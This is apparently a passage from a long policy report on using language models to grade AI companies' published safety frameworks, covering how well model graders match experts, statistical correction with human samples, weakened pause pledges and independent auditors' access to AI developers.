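| Meta | The type and number of chips it used | The type of chip and hours of use, but not the number |

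Language models are well suited to this work, and investors already use them to compare filings across years. But the method can't reveal what a company never disclosed, and it may make companies wary of publishing details they might later want to withdraw. Some changes have innocent reasons, such as a switch to a different kind of model. A grader should ask about missing information before deducting points.

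**Better-trained graders.** Developers can also train a model to rank concrete actions above vague claims. *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* reports that this made a model more reliable on kinds of claims it had not seen in training, but that enforcing the ranking too rigidly can make a model worse at handling new material.

A grader can test whatever defenses it uses with little effort by repeating Chuang and colleagues' experiment on its own rubric. It could rewrite a dozen safety frameworks, have a person check that the facts are unchanged, and grade both versions. If the rewritten frameworks score 6 points higher, the grader shouldn't treat a 6-point lead as meaningful.

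### When writing for the rubric improves disclosure

Writing for a rubric can help readers when the rubric awards points for information they need, because companies that write for it will publish that information. The 2025 Transparency Index supports this view. The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports Wan and colleagues prepared averaged 25.

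Much of the difference came from new disclosures. On 59% of the questions about data, computing power and other resources for building models, only companies that prepared their own reports earned a point. IBM, for example, disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. Wan and colleagues also say the index prompted some companies to reveal how they protect their models from theft.

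Companies that agree to write a report may already be more open than others. Wan and colleagues checked this with six questions on which a report makes no difference, such as whether the company has released its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work). Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote reports were therefore somewhat more open already, but this gap is much smaller than the twofold difference in total scores, which suggests that writing the report also raised their scores.

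A report alone doesn't guarantee a good score. Anthropic didn't write one but scored 46, ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all did. Anthropic did put some effort into responding to its draft scores, though.

In 2025 the index gave companies a sample answer for each question for the first time. IBM followed the samples' format almost everywhere and filled it with real figures. Standard answers are easier to compare, but copying would be a problem if a company could earn the point by repeating the sample without adding any information of its own.

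Effort still distorts a ranking when some companies can put more of it into their reports than others. One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy to prepare a report. A model grader could reduce this unfairness by drafting a report for every company from public documents, listing the questions it could not answer, and giving each company the same amount of time to answer them.

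## How closely models match expert graders, and how to correct them

A model that ignores padding and polish can still give the wrong score. Safety disclosures have no known correct scores, so researchers usually test a model by comparing its scores with experts' scores. No published study seems to have done this with independent expert scores for AI companies' safety frameworks. The closest evidence is on grading research proposals, government policy papers and AI model documentation.

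### Agreement among experts as the benchmark

Experts disagree, so no model can match all of them. A fair benchmark is how often a second expert matches the first. Suppose two experts compare pairs of frameworks, and each independently picks the better one 87% of the time. They will agree on about 77% of the pairs, because both are right on about 76% and both are wrong on a little under 2%. A flawless grader would match each expert on only 87% of the pairs. A model that matches one expert 77% of the time does as well as a second expert, and one that matches 80% of the time may be more accurate than either.

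A grade can match the experts' grades and still be wrong. The calculation assumes that experts make their mistakes independently. If they share a false belief, such as that a certain test reliably catches dangerous models, they will agree with each other, and a model trained on their writing will probably agree with them too. Chuang and colleagues could check their climate grader against CDP's A-List, and credit agencies can check their ratings against later defaults, but there is no equivalent check for grades of safety frameworks yet.

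### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the task that depends most on judgment, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The four then split into pairs, discussed their scores and revised them.

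Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion didn't change that. Agreement was clearly better than chance only among researchers who were still strongly confident after the discussion. Even for them, the rise from 59% to 68% could be luck, because the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

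A model sorted the discussion transcripts by the cause of each disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work. In 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading could fix these last two problems, but not the differences in expectations and weights.

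To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

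The test therefore covers only choices that at least one expert found clear. Most real gradings include many closer calls. If experts agree on close calls no more often than chance, nobody can use their choices to judge a model on those calls.

### Models did little better than guessing

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the worst matched them about 41% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed at random on 92 pairs, the highest score would typically have been about 60%, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of any skill.

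Some evidence suggests that the skill is real. With more reasoning, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a separate setup where it scored one proposal at a time. But no other model improved with more reasoning in both setups. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Two biases explain part of the failure. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is worse than guessing.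 When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

A model grading safety frameworks could easily favor text that repeats the wording of its prompt. If one criterion is "describes how the company will respond to incidents", the model may rate a framework that repeats those words above one with a better plan. When a model compares two documents, swapping their order is an easy way to check whether order affects the result, and averaging the results from both orders removes part of that effect.

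A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. The objection is reasonable for both the 77% and the 60%. SaferAI's graders, who justified every score in writing, probably read far more closely than the researchers did.

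### When experiments decide who is right

Models do better when their work is judged by results rather than by experts' opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The score measures how much computing power a model needs to reach the same result as a human expert. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

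The two tests measure different skills. TasteVal's models designed experiments and learned from the outcomes, while TASTE's models judged plans before anyone had tried them. TASTE also used earlier models. Still, the contrast suggests that a low match with experts may not simply reflect bad judgment. When researchers disagree about what would work, some of them must be wrong, and the model may sometimes be right.

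The possibility that a model has better judgment than the experts doesn't help much in grading a safety framework. A regulator can't run an experiment to find out whether a danger threshold is low enough, so it can't tell whether the model's judgment is better or worse than the experts'.

### Comparing government policies

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), by researchers at Japan's AI Safety Institute, tested a task that takes less forecasting. Models scored how similar two policy documents are on each of 15 topics, such as incident reporting and data quality, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). ChatGPT first listed the activities in each document and sorted them by topic. Five open models, including Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b, then summarized and compared the lists and gave the scores.

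Three AI safety researchers scored two of the comparisons, which had 30 items in total. Both compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with a US policy, first the White House's 2023 executive order on AI and then its 2025 action plan. On average, the models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points.

Semitsu and colleagues describe the researchers' agreement as high, but their published scores show a more mixed picture. All three gave the same score on 8 of the 30 items, and on 11 items at least two of them differed by two points or more. On international cooperation in the 2025 plan, for example, they gave a 4, a 5 and a 2. These figures, the first two calculated from the published scores, put the models' errors in context:

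| Grader | Average distance from an expert's score |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.8 points |
| Someone who gives every item a 2 | 1.1 points |
| The five models | 1 to 2 points |

A grader that gave every item a 2 without reading anything would have done about as well as the best of these models. The models' scores were therefore close to useless here, even though the experts agreed only moderately with each other, with an average quadratically weighted kappa of about 0.65 between two experts.

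The prompt probably explains much of this. It described each score in only a few words and gave no examples, and Semitsu and colleagues also suspect this was the problem. Stronger models would probably do better too. But the test also made the task easier. It left out mistakes from the first step, in which ChatGPT listed the activities, and the researchers read summaries and comparisons of the kind the models produce, which may have pulled their scores closer together.

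The models' average errors depended more on the model than on the expert it was compared with. Against any one expert, the models' average errors differed by 0.4 to 0.7 points, while comparing the same model with a different expert changed its error by only about 0.3 points.

### Checking what documentation discloses

Models' grades were much closer to people's in Xu and colleagues' study of code-writing models, where the grader answers five yes-or-no questions about how specific and checkable a disclosure is. Two annotators independently scored the same 80 document-topic pairs without seeing the model's answers.

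| Who is compared | Same score | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 79% | 0.87 |
| The model and the annotators | 69% | 0.80 |

The difference in kappa is not statistically significant, but the model could still be noticeably worse than a second person, since the 95% interval runs from 0.19 worse to 0.02 better. The annotators were two of the paper's authors and knew the scheme well, so two outsiders might have agreed less.

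The model was Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, was one of the five in the Japanese study. The difference in results is probably due more to the task and the detailed questions than to any improvement in the model.

Xu and colleagues also ran the model twice more on all 230 combinations in their human-scored sample. Apart from three requests that failed, every rerun gave the same score as before. The model's scores still differed from the annotators' on 31% of the items both had scored, so consistency between runs does not show that the scores are accurate.

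### Which safety criteria resemble which task

| Task | Agreement between experts | Agreement between models and experts | A similar question about a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better research proposal (Baig and colleagues) | 77% on clear cases | 60% for the best model | Are the danger thresholds low enough? |
| Judge how similar two policies are (Semitsu and colleagues) | 0.8 points apart on average | 1 to 2 points apart | How closely do the company's security measures follow the EU's Code of Practice? |
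| Judge how checkable a disclosure is (Xu and colleagues) | Kappa of 0.87 | Kappa of 0.80 | Does the framework name who can stop a deployment? |

A grader only has to find a passage and read it correctly to say who can stop a deployment. Comparing a framework with the Code requires deciding how much overlap counts as close. Judging whether a threshold is low enough requires predicting what future models will be able to do and deciding how much risk is acceptable, and experts differ on both.

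SaferAI's rubric mostly measures whether a commitment is present and how firm it is, so most of its 65 criteria should be nearer the bottom of the table. The Future of Life Institute's panel also judges quality, so more of its indicators belong at the top. In the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, the two most important criteria, on whether a framework would keep risk acceptable, are also the hardest to delegate to a model.

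The order of the table shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because the studies used different models, scales and prompts. Graders can also disagree even when the source is factual. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025), people rated five older models' answers to questions about companies' annual reports, and they agreed only modestly on qualities such as clarity and completeness. Narrow questions with definite answers seem to improve agreement.

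A rubric writer can split a broad criterion into narrower questions. For example, "Oversight is credible" could become three questions: whether the framework names an oversight body, whether that body can stop a release, and whether it reports to someone outside management. A model can probably answer all three. But a company could meet all three by appointing the chief executive's friends to the body, so an expert still has to judge whether the oversight would work.

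### Correcting a model with a human sample

Even a biased model can be useful if experts check a random sample of its scores, because the sample shows how far off the model is on average. Survey statisticians have long used this idea, which they call the "difference estimator". *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalizes it for machine learning.

The calculation for an average is short:

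Corrected mean = model's mean over all scores + mean of (expert's score − model's score) over the checked scores

In an invented example, a model grades twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.42. Experts grade 100 of the 780 items, picked at random, without seeing the model's scores. Their scores average 0.12 lower than the model's on the same items, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30.

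The corrected mean is 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30. Its standard error is 0.30/√100 = 0.03, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.06. So the experts' average over all 780 scores would probably be between 0.24 and 0.36. The model's mean of 0.42 is well above that range, so the model scores too high on average.

The model doesn't necessarily save any work. Suppose the experts' 100 scores also have a standard deviation of 0.30. Then their plain average has the same margin of 0.06, and the experts could have ignored the model altogether. The method pays off when the model's scores rise and fall with the experts', because the gaps between them are then more uniform. This is how many scores the experts must check for a margin of 0.06:

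| Standard deviation of the gaps | Scores to check |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 44 |
| 0.15 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 11 |

A model that always scores 0.12 too high is therefore more useful than one whose errors average zero but vary widely. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic's *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the model's scores less weight when they correlate weakly with the experts' scores.

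Some of the spread in the gaps between model and expert scores comes from disagreement among the experts. In the Japanese study, the typical gap between two experts (the root mean square) was about 1.1 points out of 5, or 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. On criteria like those, even an excellent model's gaps from an expert's scores would be fairly spread out. Having two experts score each checked item and averaging their scores would reduce the spread.

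### Why the correction works better for an industry than for a company

An average over twelve companies is useful for tracking an industry, but most readers want to know about individual companies. Each company gets about eight of the 100 checks if they are spread evenly. The standard error for one company is then 0.30/√8, or about 0.11, and the margin of error is about 0.21.

That is too wide to rank companies with similar scores, and perhaps even those with very different scores. The gap between two companies would have a margin of about 0.29, while in SaferAI's grading only 26 points out of 100 separate Anthropic in first place from Cohere in last. To get one company's margin down to 0.05, experts would have to check about 45 of its 65 criteria, even after accounting for the checked scores no longer needing estimates, so they might as well grade the whole framework.

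A grader can instead apply the same correction to every company, which in the example means subtracting 0.12 from each score. This corrects the overall level but leaves the ranking unchanged. It also assumes that the model overscores every company by the same amount. Eight checks per company would be too few to detect an advantage of 0.10 for the model's own maker, so it makes sense to check many more of that company's scores than of the others'.

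Correcting each type of criterion separately is more promising. A model may score accurately whether a framework names a responsible person but give far too high a score for the adequacy of its safeguards. If experts check 50 scores of each type, each correction has a standard error of about 0.04. The two corrections can change the ranking because companies differ in how many of their points come from each type.

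### Choosing which scores to check

The simple formula requires experts to check a random sample of scores. Experts would prefer to check the scores that several models disagree about, but those are likely to have the biggest errors, so they would not represent the rest.

Suppose the models agree on 700 of the 780 scores and disagree on 80, and the experts check 50 from each group. The model's scores turn out to be 0.05 too high on average in the first group and 0.40 too high in the second. The plain average of the 100 errors, 0.225, would be much too large a correction. Weighting each group's average error by the group's share of all 780 scores gives (700 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.40)/780, or about 0.09.

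Xu and colleagues used such weights to correct for sampling some kinds of documents and scores more heavily than others. Over all 230 items, the weighted kappa between the model and the annotators was 0.83. A grader that uses this weighting can have experts check the disputed scores closely and still get a fair estimate of the average error, as long as the experts also check a random sample of the undisputed ones.

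A correction applies only to the rubric and model version it was made for. A new version can shift every score, so experts have to check a new sample, or the new version should at least grade the items the experts have already scored.

### Showing the model what experts think

Putting the experts' rubric or some of their scores in the prompt might also prevent errors. Baig and colleagues tested both. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 60% of pairs with the rubric and 46% without it. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the rubric raised GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%.

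The models' written reasons suggest that the examples didn't help more because the models often picked up shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, that didn't carry over to other proposals. Similarly, a model grading safety frameworks might learn to reward Anthropic's and OpenAI's vocabulary if it saw examples in which their frameworks scored high.

Examples are still worth trying on narrower criteria, where they can show the model what "partially addressed" means. But expert-scored examples used in the prompt can't also be used to test the model. Whoever runs the grading should set aside a separate sample of expert-scored disclosures, keep those scores out of the prompt, and use only that sample to measure agreement and calculate the correction.

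### A test protocol

Anyone who plans to publish grades from a language model could run the following test first. The numbers assume twelve frameworks and 65 criteria.

1. **Have two experts score the same sample.** Each scores about 100 randomly chosen items alone, without seeing the model's scores, and states a level of confidence. That is 200 judgments, about a quarter of the 780 in a full grading by one person. They can discuss their differences afterward, but the grader should keep the original scores, because only those measure how much experts disagree.
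2. **Run the model several times.** Five runs on every item will show which scores are unstable. If the model compares documents in pairs, half of the runs should reverse the order.
3. **Use several models.** Models from at least three developers should grade everything, and the grader should test each model's scores as well as their average.
4. **Alter the documents.** Masking the company's name, adding generic text or polishing the style shouldn't change the score. Deleting a deadline or changing "will" to "may" should lower it on the criteria concerned and leave the others alone.
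5. **Publish the results by criterion.** Readers need the experts' agreement with each other, the model's agreement with the experts, the spread between runs, and the size of any correction with its margin.

The altered documents are especially useful because the right answer is known in advance. If someone deletes the only deadline in a framework and the model's score doesn't change, the model has failed on that criterion, regardless of how experts grade the framework.

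Results by criterion also make it possible to decide who should grade what. These kappas are invented:

| Criterion | Two experts | Model and experts | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names who can stop a deployment | 0.85 | 0.82 | The model grades, and experts check a sample |
| Security measures follow the EU's Code | 0.65 | 0.30 | Experts grade until a better prompt closes the gap |
| Danger thresholds are low enough | 0.20 | 0.18 | Several experts grade, and readers see the full range of their scores |

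With only twelve frameworks, a kappa for a single criterion would be very imprecise, so a grader should pool similar criteria or include older versions of the frameworks. On the thresholds, the model agrees with the experts almost as well as they agree with each other. It would pass a test that only compared it with a second expert, but the experts agree so little that a reader couldn't learn much from any single score, whether a person or a model gave it.

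## What a document's grade says about the company's conduct

Even a grader that matched experts on every criterion could be wrong about the company, because a document can mislead the experts too. A grade might measure what a company has written, how good the practice it describes is, or whether the company follows it. For whistleblowing, the AI Safety Index has a separate indicator for each of these, and Meta's results show how far apart they can be:

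| Question | Reviewers' findings on Meta |
|---|---|
| Has the company published its policy? | No |
| Is the policy good? | Reasonably good |
| Can employees speak up safely? | Doubtful, because Meta enforced an agreement not to criticize the company and suppressed dissent in other cases |

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that whistleblowing records didn't match policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. They disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there, which would also be true if everyone were afraid to complain.

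Evidence about conduct is much harder to find on most other topics. The institute can't verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It doesn't grade companies' spending on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

SaferAI's scores have the same problem, and they don't measure quality either. They can also be too low, since a careful company may publish little. Stelling and colleagues still think a low score is informative, because they chose practices that they believe companies should document publicly.

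### Whether text scores track penalties

One way to test a text-based score is to compare it with something the company didn't write, such as an official penalty. *DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 9,369 annual reports from non-financial Chinese companies for 2021 to 2023.

A language model picked out environmental terms in each report, then used web searches to help judge whether the company had acted on each term or only mentioned it. A company's text score is the share of terms backed by action. The researchers flagged a company for greenwashing if its text score was above the industry average but its environmental rating from an outside agency was below average.

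Flagged companies were more likely to receive an environmental penalty in the same year. The study's averages and simplest regression imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 reports:

| | Penalty | No penalty | Share with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 131 | 99 | 57% |
| Not flagged | 386 | 384 | 50% |

The difference remained at about 6 to 7 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for industry, year, debt, profits and other company features. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. A regulator who inspected only the flagged companies would miss about three quarters of those that received penalties.

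The result is also weak evidence about the text itself, because the flag is partly based on the agency's rating. Companies with poor environmental ratings may get more penalties whatever they write, and the agency may have lowered some ratings because of penalties. A cleaner test would check whether, among companies with below-average ratings, those with high text scores received more penalties than those with low scores.

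Timing is another problem, because companies write their annual reports after the year ends and already know about that year's penalties. A company penalized for polluting a river might describe its new filters in detail, which would raise its text score. The penalty would then have caused the flag. Companies that disclosed nothing scored zero and could never be flagged, and some of them probably had little pollution to disclose or be penalized for.

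The researchers tried to rule out such explanations by using the previous year's flag to predict the current one. This doesn't help much if a lasting feature of the company, such as an old factory, affects both its flags and its penalties. When they also took the previous year's penalties into account, the estimated effect fell from about 8 percentage points to 5.

*DeepGreen* is therefore weak evidence that a mismatch between a company's text and its rating is a warning sign, but it isn't evidence that companies with better text behave better.

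Nobody could run a similar test on AI companies yet. It would need grades published before the conduct in question and a reliable record of violations afterward. The new state laws may eventually produce such a record, but with only a dozen or so safety frameworks, a few violations would not show whether high grades predict good conduct.

### Broken and rewritten promises

A framework can be a poor guide to what a company does. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of the framework also set specific danger thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month after the model's release, no longer had them.

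A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found several weaker passages:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | xAI will notify law enforcement "immediately" | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
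| Google DeepMind | The threshold for AI speeding up AI research gives an example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |

Neither company clearly justified the change, so outsiders can't tell whether each company had learned that the old wording was a mistake or wanted more freedom. A company might also simplify its public document while making its internal rules stricter.

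The most important changes concern pause pledges, which are promises to stop developing or releasing a model if the company can't control its risks. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic now says only that it will consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest grade among the nine companies.

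When Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, it published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues cite as a good example of how to change a framework. Part of the reasoning was already in the previous version, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors are less careful.

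Any one company can reasonably argue that its risk should be measured against its competitors', but the argument becomes dangerous when all of them use it, because one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a pause if leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, but neither has promised to stop first.

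A company that changes a pledge before the pledge applies hasn't broken it, but the change is evidence of how long the company's promises last. A grade based only on the current document leaves that evidence out. Weakening a pledge can even make a company look more consistent, since weak promises are easier to keep than strong ones. Graders should therefore report the strength of a company's promises separately from its record of keeping them.

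### What inside access adds

Checking whether a company keeps its promises usually requires inside information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. Auditors could examine training processes, how computing power is allocated and records of decisions, and could interview staff. Public documents rarely give enough detail to show how a company tested a model, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

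The proposal covers whole companies, not only the models they release. This matters because a model can be dangerous while only employees have access to it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside testing finished only after employees had been using the model widely. No other company told the institute how its outside tests relate to internal use.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all developers of leading models. The next level, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, uses more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest level, auditors could rule out major deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Some of the proposal's co-authors work at organizations that assess AI companies,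 such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the idea.

Anthropic has since partly done this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms go further than any promise in the twelve frameworks that SaferAI graded, all of which scored 0% on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

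METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, show what access to a private version can reveal. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version METR read, in which Anthropic's best estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

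The public wording wasn't false, and a model grader would probably have given it full credit for being clear and including a number. Only someone with the private version could see how much uncertainty Anthropic had left out. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

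An expert reader can also find that a report's reasoning is weak. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that the same section of Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the way it divided the questions. A grader that checks only whether a report contains evidence would have given the report credit for the survey.

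### Verdicts without the evidence

When an evaluator has inside access, outsiders have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, because they often can't see what the evaluator saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

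Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

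As a partial solution, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report but give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then check whether the evidence supports the conclusions without publishing any secrets.

Independence is another open question. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. An evaluator with a large commercial stake in the partnership may find it harder to publish bad news. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and recommend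 urgently seeking payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Even people inside a company can miss a failure for a long time. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content. During those months, an honest description of the safeguards could have been wrong, so auditors have good reason to test safeguards themselves as well as read about them. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

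### What a model grader can still check

A language model can't investigate a company by reading its safety framework, but it can make a list of the company's promises and search for evidence that the company kept them. How well this works depends on whether keeping the promise leaves a public trace. Here are four commitments from the 2025 frameworks:

| Commitment | Evidence that the company kept it | Can a model check it from public documents? |
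|---|---|---|
| xAI will share the results of its safety tests | A model card | Yes |
| G42 will have an outside audit every year | An auditor's report | Only if someone publishes it |
| Microsoft will retest its models at least every six months | Dated test results | Only if Microsoft publishes them |
| NVIDIA will hold regular safety drills | Internal records and interviews with staff | No |

The model should label each promise as kept, broken or impossible to check, and quote its evidence. It shouldn't count missing evidence as a broken promise unless the company promised to publish that evidence. Otherwise it would label NVIDIA's promise to run drills as broken only because NVIDIA hadn't written about them. A person should check every apparent breach before anyone publishes it, since the model may have missed a document.

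A model comparing successive versions of a framework can easily find a change from "will" to "may", but it is harder to tell whether a change is for the worse. For example, thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic replaced simple definitions of its risk thresholds with more detailed ones in August 2026. More detailed thresholds are easier to check, but they could also be harder to reach. The model should therefore flag the change, quote both versions and any explanation the company gave, and let experts judge it.

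A model could reveal more by comparing a company's framework with system cards, job advertisements, court filings and executives' statements to lawmakers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. A model could search for such contradictions equally thoroughly at every company, which would be fairer than relying on the cases reviewers happen to remember.

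The same methods would be more powerful inside a company. An evaluator with access to both the public and private versions of a risk report could have a model list every place where the public version is more confident. This would probably have found the sentence about the factor of 2. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could analyze or summarize material too sensitive for a company to share directly. The auditor would depend on the model's reading and on the company having supplied all the relevant files, so the auditor should choose the model and be able to inspect a random sample of the originals.
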